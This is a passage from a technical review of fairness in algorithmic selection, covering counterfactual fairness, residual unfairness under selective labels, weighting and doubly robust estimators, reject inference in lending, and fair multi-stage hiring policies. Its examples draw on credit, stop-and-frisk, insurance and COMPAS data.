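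The result is a lottery because an average can equal the highest chance of admission only if every chance in it is that high. Some kind of applicant has the highest chance, and fairness requires it to equal the average chance of all the people that such an applicant might have been in the other group. Each of those people must therefore have the highest chance too. If the applicant might have had any score at all in the other group, this includes everyone in that group. The chance of each member of the first group must equal an average over the other group, so it is also the highest.

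This proof changes both the score and the race on the file. If the policy instead receives the true race wherever it uses race directly, as in the paper's worked equations for the test-score path, the same reasoning shows that the policy must be a lottery within each race, though the odds may differ between races.

If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, a fair policy could use age but still couldn't use test scores. The researchers consider this an unintended consequence of the formula.

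The exception is when changing the group shifts every score by the same amount. The hiring example has such a shift, so the employer could satisfy counterfactual fairness with two bars 8 points apart. The simulation falls outside the exception only because of the term E·M. Along the test-score path, moving a member of the target group to the other group adds 4+M points, an amount that depends on preparation the college cannot see. Without the E·M term, the shift would be 4 points for everyone, and a policy with two bars could be fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, since test scores probably depend on race in complicated ways. That is plausible, but the lottery then follows from assumptions about how one person's counterfactual score differs from another's, and these assumptions are among the hardest to check.

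Conditioning on fewer characteristics also avoids the forced lottery. For instance, the college could require equality on average among applicants from the same region, rather than among those with the same race and score. Policies that meet this requirement can use test scores, but the dominance theorem typically still applies to them.

### What if fairness matters for its own sake?

In this theorem, a policy is "Pareto dominated" when decision-makers with consistent preferences would all prefer another policy. The term usually suggests that a change would benefit some people and harm nobody, but here an applicant who loses a place in a swap is worse off, and the comparison doesn't count that applicant's preferences.

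The preferences also depend only on who gets selected. This fits *consequentialism*, which *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) defines roughly as the view that "outcomes are all that matter". Someone may instead believe that equally qualified people are entitled to equal chances whatever their group, even if performance suffers somewhat. This belief cannot be expressed as a value for each hire, because the gap between two groups' chances depends on the whole policy. A person who holds it could consistently refuse a swap that improves performance but widens the gap. The theorem shows that following this principle means giving up some performance, but it does not show that the principle is mistaken.

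The argument is stronger against people who defend a fairness constraint as a way to help a disadvantaged group, because in the simulation the college could have admitted more of the target group and produced more graduates without the constraint. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that popular constraints often worsen outcomes for members of marginalized groups and can leave every group worse off.

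The assumption that everyone ranks applicants alike within a group is also questionable. The ranking depends on r(x), which depends on what counts as a good outcome. If some directors trust the firm's performance ratings and others think the ratings penalize people with an unfamiliar accent, they will rank applicants from the same group differently, and a swap that the first directors prefer may not appeal to the others. The better policies that the theorem guarantees may also use a different threshold for each race, which the law may forbid.

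*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) offers a compromise. Its planner starts with the policies the law allows, discards each one that another would improve on for one group without making the other worse off, and picks the least unfair of the rest. The planner never gives up a benefit to one group that would leave the other no worse off, but may accept a larger gap between groups than a strict fairness constraint would allow.

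## Why can a policy be fair in the records but unfair to applicants?

Because of selective labels, an analyst can directly check equal opportunity and equalized odds only among people whom past decision-makers selected. If those decision-makers were stricter with one group, the people they selected from each group differ from that group's applicants in different ways. A policy can then have equal error rates among past borrowers but unequal ones among applicants. Kallus and Zhou call the disparity that remains *residual unfairness*. An analyst can correct for it by weighting the records or by predicting the missing outcomes, if positivity holds and there is no unrecorded confounder.

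### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose two groups of loan applicants each contain 100 qualified people, 50 with high credit scores and 50 with low scores. Past lenders approved all 100 qualified people in group 0. In group 1, they approved the 50 with high scores but only 10 of the 50 with low scores.

A new policy selects everyone with a high score and nobody else. It selects 50 of the 100 qualified people in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. In the records, however, its true positive rate is 50/100 = 50% for group 0 and 50/60 = 83% for group 1, so an auditor would conclude that it favours group 1. To equalize the recorded rates, the lender might select only 60% of group 1's high scorers, chosen at random.

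| True positive rate | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting all high scorers, in the records | 50% | 83% |
| Selecting all high scorers, among applicants | 50% | 50% |
| After the adjustment, in the records | 50% | 50% |
| After the adjustment, among applicants | 50% | 30% |

The adjusted policy selects 30 of the 60 qualified people in group 1's records, but only 30 of the 100 qualified people who applied. The adjustment creates a gap of 20 percentage points against the group that past lenders treated more harshly. The lender could instead have raised group 0's rate to 83% by also selecting two thirds of its low scorers, but the gap would then have been 33 points, with true rates of 83% for group 0 and 50% for group 1.

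If there is no unrecorded confounder, a credit model fitted to approved applicants also gives the right probability for refused ones. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that a model's average performance can still change. The average depends on the mix of people in each group, and selection alters that mix.

The most misleading check, and one a lender might easily make, is to test its current policy on the people that policy accepted. Every qualified person in those records was accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal opportunity always appears to hold in such data, however unfair the policy is.

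### When the bias keeps its direction

Kallus and Zhou's general result starts from a simple identity. For each group, let Δ be the true positive rate among all applicants minus the rate in the records. If a policy has equal recorded rates in groups a and b, then

true TPR of a − true TPR of b = Δ_a − Δ_b.

In the adjusted loan policy, Δ is zero for group 0 and −20 points for group 1, so group 0 is ahead by 20 points. If the records had distorted both rates equally, the adjustment would have worked.

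Δ depends on the policy's cutoff, and a fairness adjustment usually gives each group a different cutoff. Kallus and Zhou therefore looked for conditions that show which group is disadvantaged even when the exact cutoffs are unknown. Their strongest condition compares the scores of qualified people in the records with the scores of all qualified applicants. If the recorded scores are generally lower than the applicants' scores in group a and generally higher in group b, past lenders gave more benefit of the doubt to group a. A policy with equal recorded rates then never favours group b, and for some cutoffs it puts group b at a disadvantage.

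This condition will often fail, because a sensible lender prefers applicants who are more likely to repay in both groups, which raises the recorded scores in both. A weaker condition, which can still hold in that case, is that every value of Δ_a is greater than every value of Δ_b over some range of cutoffs. Any policy that equalizes the recorded rates with both cutoffs in that range will disadvantage group b. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants and hid the outcomes of those a past lender had refused. In that simulation, every policy with equal recorded true positive rates between 58% and 95% was unfair to the disadvantaged group.

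The unfairness comes from which members of a group the lenders approved, not how many. If past lenders had approved 60 of group 1's qualified applicants at random, about 30 would have had high scores and 30 low scores, and the recorded rate would have been close to the true 50%. Kallus and Zhou prove that there is no residual unfairness when past selection depended only on group membership.

The bias can also disadvantage an unexpected group. Researchers treated the accepted applicants in a credit-card dataset as the whole population, hid some of them, and compared people below the median age of about 32 with older people. When they hid the 10% with the lowest incomes, fairness adjustments based on the remaining applicants disadvantaged younger people over a range of cutoffs. When they hid the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the adjustments disadvantaged older people. An auditor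 who knows only that past selection was uneven therefore can't tell which group an adjustment will hurt.

### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou's main case study uses records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police officers stopped, questioned and sometimes searched people on reasonable suspicion of a crime. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. The police find out whether someone is carrying a weapon only by searching them, so these records also cover a selected population. Unlike a loan approval, a search harms the person whose outcome it reveals.

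The researchers used records of stops for suspected weapon possession to fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability that a search would find no weapon. They imagined the police using this model to decide whom to stop across the city. They adjusted the policy so that, among people in the records, it wrongly targeted the same share of innocent people in each of five racial groups.

To estimate what would happen among all residents, they weighted each stop by the share of the city's population with that person's precinct and race, divided by the same group's share of stops. Weights were capped at 10. The table shows the percentage of innocent people whom the adjusted policies would target.

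| | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the records | 11% | 14% |
| White residents | 11% | 15% |
| Black residents | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic residents | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic residents | 20% | 22% |
| Other residents | 16% | 17% |

Both policies pass the fairness test in the records, but both would burden every other group more than white residents. These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resemble other residents in everything else the model uses, including 30 indicators of the officers' reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, because officers stopped people for those reasons, and other residents would presumably show fewer of them. The study is better evidence that differences in location and race can undo a fairness adjustment than of how many innocent people each policy would target.

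### Weighting the records

The same idea corrects the lending example. Suppose 100 applicants in group 1 had low scores, half of them were qualified, and past lenders approved 20 of the 100 without further information about who would repay. The propensity for these applicants was 0.2, so only 10 of the 50 qualified ones got loans. The analyst counts each of those 10 five times, because each represents five qualified low scorers. The weighted records then contain 50 qualified high scorers and 50 qualified low scorers, and the true positive rate of selecting high scorers is the correct 50%.

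This is *inverse probability weighting*. Past lenders treated the groups differently, so the analyst needs a propensity for each kind of person in each group, e(x,a) = P(S=1 | X=x, A=a). Let g be any quantity that depends on a person's file, the new decision and the outcome, such as D·Y, which is 1 for a qualified person whom the new policy selects. With no unrecorded confounder, S is unrelated to Y among people with the same x and a, so

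E[S·g / e(x,a) | x, a] = E[S | x, a] · E[g | x, a] / e(x,a) = E[g | x, a].

The last step holds because E[S | x, a] is the propensity itself, and it cancels. Averaging over all kinds of applicants gives E[S·g/e] = E[g]. The left side needs outcomes only for selected people, while the right side describes everybody. Applying this to the top and bottom of the true positive rate gives, for each group,

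TPR = (sum of D/e over qualified people in the records) / (sum of 1/e over qualified people in the records).

Multiplying all the weights in a group by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so Kallus and Zhou could use it for stop-and-frisk, where officers file no reports on people they did not stop. A lender that keeps its rejected applications can estimate e directly by fitting a model that predicts past approval from the files.

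Weighting makes estimates less precise. A standard measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Group 1's records contain 50 qualified people with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 100²/300, or about 33. The 60 weighted records give roughly the same precision as 33 unweighted ones.

### Cutoffs and very small propensities

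Now suppose that past lenders approved low scorers in group 1 with a probability of only 0.02. Each qualified low scorer in the records then counts 50 times, so the estimated true positive rate depends on how many there are. There is a 36% chance that the records contain none, which gives an estimate of 100%. There is a 37% chance that they contain one, which gives the correct estimate of 50%. If they contain two, the estimate falls to 33%. Even when the estimate is correct, the 51 qualified people in the records have an effective sample size of about 4.

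The effective sample size can be misleading, because a sample that happens to miss the rare people with enormous weights will look more informative than it is. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, simulated two million people with weights that depended partly on the outcome. The formula should have given about 96,000, but it gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000 in three simulated samples.

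Analysts often cap the weights, as Kallus and Zhou did. This makes the estimate steadier but brings back part of the bias. If the records contain one low scorer with a weight of 50 and the analyst caps it at 10, the estimated true positive rate is 50/60, the same 83% as in the original example without weights. Small propensities are more common when applicants must pass several stages, because the probabilities of passing each stage multiply.

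Weighting has no effect when past decisions followed a hard cutoff. If lenders approved every high scorer and no low scorer, everyone in the records had a propensity of 1 and so has a weight of 1. The low scorers had a propensity of zero, so nobody in the records can represent them. The estimated true positive rate of selecting high scorers is 100%, but with 100 low-scoring applicants in group 1, the true rate could be anywhere from 33%, if all of them would have repaid, to 100%, if none would.

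A lender that has changed its rules over time may be able to recover some of the missing information. Valdrighi and colleagues combine the records of every earlier policy, so the data cover any type of applicant that at least one of those policies would have accepted. If three policies each gave someone a 10% chance of being accepted, the probability that at least one would accept them is 27%. Combining records does not help with applicants whom every policy refused.

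### Predicting the missing outcomes

Instead of weighting approved applicants, an analyst can estimate how likely each applicant is to repay and use that probability in place of the outcome. Let r̂(x,a) be the estimate, from a model fitted to selected people. The *outcome-model estimator*, also called the direct method, is

TPR = (sum of D·r̂ over all applicants in the group) / (sum of r̂ over all applicants in the group).

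In group 1, 20 low scorers got loans and 10 repaid them, so the model assigns each low scorer a 0.5 probability of repaying. The 100 low-scoring applicants then count as 50 qualified people, and the estimated rate is again 50%.

There are no large weights to make this estimate unstable, and the model will produce a prediction even for applicants below a hard cutoff. But that prediction assumes that a pattern among approved applicants continues where nobody has observed it. Valdrighi and colleagues show how such errors distort a fairness measurement. When an analyst keeps the known outcomes of accepted people and predicts the rest,

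measured TPR = true TPR · (1 − rejection rate · ε / φ),

where ε is the average amount by which the model overstates rejected people's chance of being qualified, and φ is the group's qualified share according to the completed data. Take the past lenders' own decisions. They approved 60 of the 100 qualified people in group 1. If a model predicts 20 qualified people among those they refused, when there were really 40, their true positive rate appears to be 60/80, or 75%. They approved everyone qualified in group 0, so the gap between the groups looks like 25 points when it is 40. The formula also implies that the same prediction error does more damage in a group with more rejections.

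The *doubly robust estimator* starts with the model's prediction and uses weighting to correct its errors. For each applicant, the analyst calculates

Ŷ = r̂(x,a) + S·(Y − r̂(x,a)) / e(x,a)

and uses Ŷ in place of r̂ in the previous formula. Suppose the model wrongly gives group 1's low scorers a 30% chance of repaying. It predicts 30 qualified people among the 100. Among the 20 who got loans it predicts 6 repayments, but 10 people repaid. The shortfall of 4, multiplied by the weight of 5, adds 20 people and brings the total to the correct 50.

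The table shows what each estimator gives for the policy of selecting high scorers. This policy's true positive rate in group 1 is 50%. The wrong outcome model is the one just described, and the wrong propensity is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

| Estimator | Both right | Outcome model wrong | Propensity wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted records | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
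| Outcome model | 50% | 63% | 50% | 63% |
| Doubly robust | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

The doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be right, but an unrecorded confounder can make both wrong. It also divides by the propensity, so very small propensities make it unstable. Below a hard cutoff, it has no outcomes with which to correct the outcome model.

### Reject inference

Lenders faced this problem long before researchers wrote about fairness in machine learning. The simplest approach is to train and test only on approved applicants, whose outcomes are known. Methods that also use the refused applicants are called *reject inference*.

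*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on unusually good data. Monedo, a financial technology company, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way. The researchers trained scoring models on 39,579 ordinary approvals, and most methods also made some use of 18,047 refusals. They then tested the models on the random loans. The last column shows the average default rate if the lender accepted the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants.

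| Method | What it does about refused applicants | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring refusals | Leaves them out | 23.9% |
| Labelling all as bad | Treats every refused applicant as a defaulter | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | Labels them by whether their predicted risk passes a threshold | 24.6% |
| Parceling | Assigns defaults at random, at an assumed rate for each band of scores | 24.0% |
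| Heckman model | Models approval and default together, to allow for unrecorded information | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved people who resemble the whole applicant population | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only refused applicants for whom a prediction seems reliable | 22.1% |

The last method is the researchers' own. Across four measures of performance, only this method, parceling, reweighting and the Heckman model ranked above ignoring refusals, and most of the gains were small. This fits the point about the credit score in the lending example, that reject inference adds little if approval depended only on recorded information.

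Reject inference can do harm when used in a fairness check. Labelling every refused applicant as bad assumes that past lenders never wrongly refused anyone. In the lending example, this would count the 40 qualified people refused in group 1 as unqualified. The recorded true positive rate would stay at 83%, but it would now appear to be based on all applicants. Parceling usually assumes that refused people are riskier than approved people with similar scores. That is sensible if loan officers noticed something the files omit, but if they were merely prejudiced, it adds their prejudice to the data. Assuming that 30% of group 1's refused low scorers would repay, when 50% actually would, gives an estimated true positive rate of 60%.

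Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting a model's evaluation helped more than correcting its training. Their method fills in refused applicants' outcomes by random draws, using the scores behind the lender's decisions, and averages the results of many draws. Its estimates of the default rate among accepted applicants were typically off by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when they ignored refusals, 3.2 with weighting and 11.7 with a doubly robust estimator that they had to adapt to lending. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so many applicants probably had propensities close to zero, and a model with 2,409 features is hard to fit well. These tests measured overall accuracy, so they do not show which method best measures differences between groups. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) reports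 that predicting the missing outcomes can lead to smaller group disparities than reweighting, assuming no unrecorded confounder.

### Learning a policy with FairPol

An analyst who can estimate how a policy would perform among all applicants can search for the best fair one. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, do this with a method called FairPol, for a process with a single decision. The outcome may be any number, such as profit. Let π(x,a) be the probability of selecting a person and Y₀ the outcome if rejected, which for a lender's profit is simply zero. The *value* of a policy is

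V(π) = E[π(X,A)·Y + (1−π(X,A))·Y₀].

FairPol can estimate this by weighting, by an outcome model or by the doubly robust method. It offers two kinds of fairness. *Action fairness* requires that the policy not use group membership and that its recommendations be statistically independent of group, which implies demographic parity. A policy that uses postcodes instead of race could meet the first requirement but fail the second. *Value fairness* concerns the average outcome V_a in each group. One version, envy-free fairness, limits the difference between the groups' values. Another, max-min fairness, maximizes the lower value.

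The method has two steps. In the first, a neural network condenses each file into a short list of numbers. A second network predicts the outcome from these numbers, and a third predicts the person's group. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate, so the numbers are useful for predicting outcomes but contain little information about group. In the second step, FairPol trains a policy on the condensed files to maximize estimated value. For envy-free fairness, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the gap between the groups' values. For max-min fairness, it maximizes the lower of the groups' values instead.

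Frauen and colleagues tested FairPol on 3,000 simulated credit applicants. The table gives the doubly robust results for the policies FairPol learned. The unrestricted policy and the best action-fair policy used the true outcome functions.

| Policy | Overall value | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Best possible with action fairness | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
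| FairPol, action fairness | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| FairPol, action and envy-free fairness | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| FairPol, action and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

FairPol comes close to the best possible action-fair policy, so the learning method works well here. But action fairness itself removed almost all of the worse-off group's value while barely reducing the other group's. Adding max-min fairness restored the worse-off group's value to 0.73, no better than the 0.74 it had under the unrestricted policy, and halved the other group's value.

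A result in the same paper explains why. A policy that may use group membership can apply the best rule for each group separately, so maximizing overall value also maximizes each group's value, including the lower one. Max-min fairness makes a difference only when the policy can't treat the groups differently. This assumes the decision-maker can select as many people as it likes. An employer with ten posts has to divide them between the groups, even if it can use group membership.

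The choice of estimator mattered only with envy-free fairness, where the gap between the groups was 0.38 when FairPol used an outcome model, 0.75 with the doubly robust method and 0.79 with weighting. With action fairness alone or with max-min fairness, all three estimators gave nearly the same results.

The researchers also used data from an experiment in Oregon that offered free Medicaid health insurance to low-income adults. They aimed to assign insurance in a way that reduced medical costs without discriminating by sex. Action fairness cut the correlation between sex and the recommendation from 0.129 to 0.015, while estimated value fell only from 0.137 to 0.130. This is a good test of the fairness constraint, but it is an easy test of how the method handles missing outcomes because the data include costs for people with and without the offer.

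### Fair decisions and fair results

Two people can receive the same decision and benefit from it differently. For example, a training programme may admit men and women with the same files at the same rate, but women with caring duties may be less able to finish it. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, look for policies that are fair in both decisions and outcomes. Action fairness requires that people with the same file have the same chance of selection, whichever group they belong to. They call this "equal opportunity", but it compares people with the same file, whereas Hardt and colleagues' criterion compares qualified people. Outcome fairness requires that people with the same file also have the same expected outcome in either group. The outcome that matters for fairness may differ from the one the decision-maker wants to maximize. For example, an insurer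 may want to maximize revenue, while the fairness requirement applies to customers' welfare.

Both conditions can hold exactly only in special circumstances. Among people with file x, let g₁ be the difference between the groups' expected outcomes if selected and g₀ the difference if rejected. If both groups have the same chance of selection π, the difference in their expected outcomes is

π·g₁ + (1−π)·g₀.

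This can be zero only if g₁ and g₀ have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. Suppose that, among applicants with the same file, men do 6 points better than women if admitted and 2 points worse if rejected. The differences cancel when the programme admits a quarter of these applicants, since 0.25·6 = 0.75·2. Bian and colleagues prove that a doubly fair policy, if one exists, is essentially unique.

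Because the doubly fair policy is unique and its chance of selection depends only on the differences between groups, the decision-maker is not free to choose the applicants who would do best. Suppose that, among applicants with the same file, rejection leaves both groups equally well off but one group benefits more from a loan. Then g₀ is zero and g₁ is not, so the only doubly fair policy is to refuse them all.

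In practice, Bian and colleagues look for a compromise between the two kinds of fairness. They measure each kind of unfairness by an average squared difference between groups, and discard any policy if another is at least as fair on both measures and fairer on one. From the remaining policies, they choose the one with the highest value. *Fair Policy Targeting* selects policies by value first and then by fairness.

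Minimizing a weighted sum of the two measures can miss some of these compromises. In one of the researchers' examples, three policies have action unfairness of 0, 0.4 and 1, and outcome unfairness of 0.7, 0.66 and 0.5, respectively. None is fairer than another on both measures, but minimizing a weighted sum never selects the second policy, whatever the weights. Their method instead minimizes the larger of the two weighted measures and repeats this with many different weights, which can find all three.

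The researchers applied the method to 18,276 customers of a Belgian motor insurer, where the policy labels each customer as high-risk or low-risk. The method's policy had less action unfairness (0.03 versus 0.33) and less outcome unfairness (0.18 versus 1.14) than the policy that maximized estimated value, but its value was also lower (−10.16 versus −9.38). The data contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them and made them depend partly on gender, which introduced some of the unfairness that the method then removed.

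Their other study covered 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, which had admitted 179 of them. The outcome was whether a person went on to work for a start-up, and the new policy could admit no more people than the programme had. The method reached a value of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.23, and reduced action unfairness from 0.68 to 0.09 and outcome unfairness from 0.12 to 0.06. A policy designed only for action fairness lowered them further, to 0.00 and 0.02, but its value was only 0.15.

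Applied strictly, the method's rule would have ruled out the 0.22 policy, because another policy was fairer in both respects. It remained because the method allows some extra unfairness to account for estimation errors. With 335 people, the researchers' formula sets this tolerance at about 0.26, which is more than the sum of the chosen policy's two measures of unfairness. Much of the value that the method preserved in this small sample may therefore come from the tolerance.

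## How is a fair policy learned for a process with several stages?

Employers usually hire in stages. They read résumés, interview some applicants, and hire some of the people they interviewed. Jia and colleagues designed their method for such processes. It learns a rule for every stage at once from past records, and it limits the difference between two groups in how many of their qualified applicants get through the whole process. These records lack interview results for applicants the firm rejected on their résumés, as well as outcomes for everyone it did not hire.

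### The optimization problem

Take a process with two stages. X₁ is what the firm knows from the résumé, and X₂ is what it learns at the interview. S₁ and S₂ are the past decisions, and D₁ and D₂ are the new policy's. The first rule can use only X₁, while the second can use both X₁ and X₂. The method chooses the two rules to

maximize P(Y=1 | D₂=1)

subject to

P(D₁=1) ≤ u₁ and P(D₂=1) ≤ u₂

P(D₂=1) ≥ l

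D₂ ≤ D₁ for every applicant

|P(D₂=1 | Y=1, A=a) − P(D₂=1 | Y=1, A=b)| ≤ η.

The first line is the precision of the final selection. The upper limits u₁ and u₂ reflect the number of interviews and posts, and l is the smallest acceptable number of hires. All three are shares of the applicants. To illustrate the lower limit, Jia and colleagues give the example of a university that loses tuition income and leaves classrooms half empty if it admits too few students.

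The condition D₂ ≤ D₁ means that nobody rejected at the first stage can be accepted at the second. The program calculates precision and fairness from D₂ alone, so without this condition it could count people as hired even though the first-stage rule had rejected them.

The last line requires equal opportunity within a tolerance, η. If η is 0.05, the policy may hire 60% of the qualified applicants in one group and 55% in the other. These are percentages of all qualified applicants, including those who never reached an interview, so a firm can't meet the limit by screening out most of one group early and treating the remaining interviewees equally. The same program can limit differences in selection rates instead, or apply a limit at every stage.

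### What the records must satisfy at each stage

The method requires the two assumptions used for single decisions to hold at every stage. One is that, among applicants who reach a stage with identical records, the decision is unrelated to anything that comes later, including interview results and job performance. This assumption fails if a recruiter phones applicants before choosing whom to interview and keeps no notes, and the calls help predict who will do well.

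The second decision can depend on the interview results because they are in the records. This is an advantage over treating the whole process as one decision based on résumés, which would make the interview an unrecorded confounder.

Positivity must also hold at each stage. A firm that interviews many people without a degree but never hires any has no evidence about how they would perform.

### Multiplying the propensities

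The analyst estimates two propensities. The first, e₁(x₁), is the probability that an applicant got an interview, estimated from all applicants. The second, e₂(x₁,x₂), is the probability that an interviewed applicant got the job, estimated from interviewed applicants only. Because the first decision used only X₁, the probability of passing both stages is e₁·e₂. Someone with a 50% chance of an interview and then a 20% chance of a job had a 10% chance overall. If the firm hired this person, the analyst counts them ten times, for the same reason as with a single decision.

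Jia and colleagues illustrate the weights with an example of 100 candidates in which each stage reveals one yes-or-no feature. The past policy interviewed 30 of the 50 candidates with the first feature and 25 of the 50 without it.

| First feature / second feature | Interviewed | Hired | Weight of each hire | Applicants represented | Qualified hires | Qualified after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
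| Yes / yes | 15 | 15 | 1.67 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| Yes / no | 15 | 3 | 8.33 | 25 | 3 | 25 |
| No / yes | 20 | 12 | 3.33 | 40 | 9 | 30 |
| No / no | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Half of the 32 hires were qualified, but the weighted records imply that 65 of the 100 applicants were. Most of the difference comes from the second row, where three hires represent 25 applicants.

All three of those hires were qualified. If the firm wants to hire between 20% and 35% of applicants, the best policy according to these records is to hire only the 25 applicants in that row, with an estimated precision of 100%. But if only 70% of such applicants were qualified, three hires would still all be qualified 34% of the time. Maximizing estimated precision favours kinds of applicant whose few past hires happened to do well, and large weights can make those few hires count as enough people to fill every post.

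### Turning the problem into one a computer can solve

Searching over all possible rules, as the original problem requires, is impractical, so Jia and colleagues consider only linear rules. Each stage multiplies every feature by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and selects the applicant if the total is above zero. Linear rules also let people check how much each feature counts. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) also uses linear rules, along with shallow decision trees, but it covers single decisions and pursues fairness by transforming the features before learning the rule.

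The program gives each past hire a yes-or-no variable for each stage, which records whether the new rule would select that person. *Big-M constraints* tie these variables to the totals. The total can't be above zero if the variable is "no", and can be anything from zero to a large number M if it is "yes". M has to exceed any total that a useful rule would produce. Precision is a ratio, so the program minimizes its reciprocal, which it can express through conic constraints. The result is a *mixed binary conic program*, which commercial solvers can handle.

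These solvers can't handle the strict requirement that a total be above zero, so the method adds a small margin ε. It counts people with a total between zero and ε in whichever way makes each constraint harder to meet. These people count as selected towards the upper limits and as rejected towards the lower limit. For the fairness check, the program counts them as selected in one group and rejected in the other, and then the other way round. A person needs a total of at least ε at the first stage to be eligible for the second. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy meeting these stricter conditions also meets the original ones on the weighted records. However, the stricter conditions may make the program miss a slightly more precise policy.

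The published program checks that nobody returns after a rejection, but only for people in the records, so a firm has to apply both rules to each new applicant. The program also checks the first-stage limit using data on people who passed both stages, but weights them only for the first stage. In the example above, this gives the share of applicants with the first feature as 52% instead of the correct 50%. Using the weights for both stages would remove the error.

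### The synthetic test

Jia and colleagues first tested the method on simulated candidates whose true qualification has the same distribution in both groups. Candidates count as qualified if their true qualification is above a fixed level. The first-stage score adds noise to the true qualification and subtracts half a point for 20% of the minority group and 10% of the majority group. The second-stage score is half a point too low for everyone in the minority group and half a point too high for everyone in the majority group. Past selectors chose candidates at random, but were more likely to choose those with higher scores.

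On more than 200,000 simulated candidates, the past policy had a precision of 68.57% and a gap of 0.050 between the groups' true positive rates. The method, trained on 800 candidates, produced policies with an average precision of 76.51% and a gap of 0.031. In relative terms, precision rose by 11.6% and the gap shrank by 38%. The abstract attributes these two percentages to datasets adapted from a public repository, but they match the results on simulated candidates.

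The past policy was easy to beat because its decisions were so random. A candidate who scored zero at both stages, well below the qualifying level of one, still had a 25% chance of selection.

The limit on the gap also lowered precision by about 18 percentage points in this test. Without it, policies trained on 800 candidates had an average precision of 95.0% and a gap of 0.174. A likely reason for the loss is that the rules do not take group as an input, so they can't add back the point that separates the two groups' second-stage scores. They can only narrow the gap by relying less on that score, which is the less noisy of the two scores.

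The researchers tested whether weighting helps when there is no fairness constraint. If a policy selected too many or too few people, they removed or added candidates at random before measuring precision.

| Training candidates | Precision with weights | Precision without weights | Runs outside a second-stage limit, with weights | Runs outside a second-stage limit, without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
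| 100 | 82.9% ± 12.6 | 69.8% ± 29.4 | 80% | 80% |
| 800 | 95.0% ± 4.6 | 51.3% ± 37.7 | 40% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 94.7% ± 3.8 | 16.1% ± 20.7 | 20% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 95.9% ± 2.1 | 41.9% ± 35.1 | 0% | 80% |

Each row averages five runs, and the figures after ± are standard deviations. Weighting clearly helps, but the table may exaggerate how much. A precision of 16% is lower than that of a lottery among all candidates, which would be at least 24%. The solver had only four minutes per run, and Jia and colleagues warn that it may not have found the best policy with 2,000 or 3,000 candidates. At 3,000, the runs with weights took the full four minutes on average. An employer with tens of thousands of past applications would need more computing time or an approximate method.

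### Tests on income, credit and COMPAS data

The researchers could not find a public dataset from a multi-stage selection process, so they built some from three datasets that contain everyone's outcome. The outcomes are whether a person earns more than $50,000 (the Adult census data), has good credit (German) or reoffends (COMPAS). The groups are defined by gender in the first two and ethnicity in COMPAS. Three times for each dataset, they split the features at random between two stages and simulated a biased selection process. They trained policies on 200 people and repeated each test 20 times. In the fair version, they set η to the gap left by the simulated past policy.

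| Simulation | Past policy: precision, gap | No fairness limit: precision, gap | With limit: precision, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 1 | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.05, 0.26 ± 0.19 | 0.51 ± 0.04, 0.17 ± 0.13 |
| Adult 2 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.45 ± 0.05, 0.21 ± 0.15 | 0.44 ± 0.05, 0.16 ± 0.12 |
| Adult 3 | 0.27, 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.05, 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.37 ± 0.06, 0.14 ± 0.12 |
| German 1 | 0.76, 0.16 | 0.78 ± 0.12, 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.13, 0.05 ± 0.05 |
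| German 2 | 0.76, 0.17 | 0.82 ± 0.11, 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.13, 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| German 3 | 0.72, 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.09, 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.08, 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| COMPAS 1 | 0.52, 0.13 | 0.67 ± 0.04, 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.09, 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| COMPAS 2 | 0.51, 0.12 | 0.57 ± 0.07, 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.04, 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| COMPAS 3 | 0.53, 0.16 | 0.59 ± 0.05, 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.06, 0.06 ± 0.03 |

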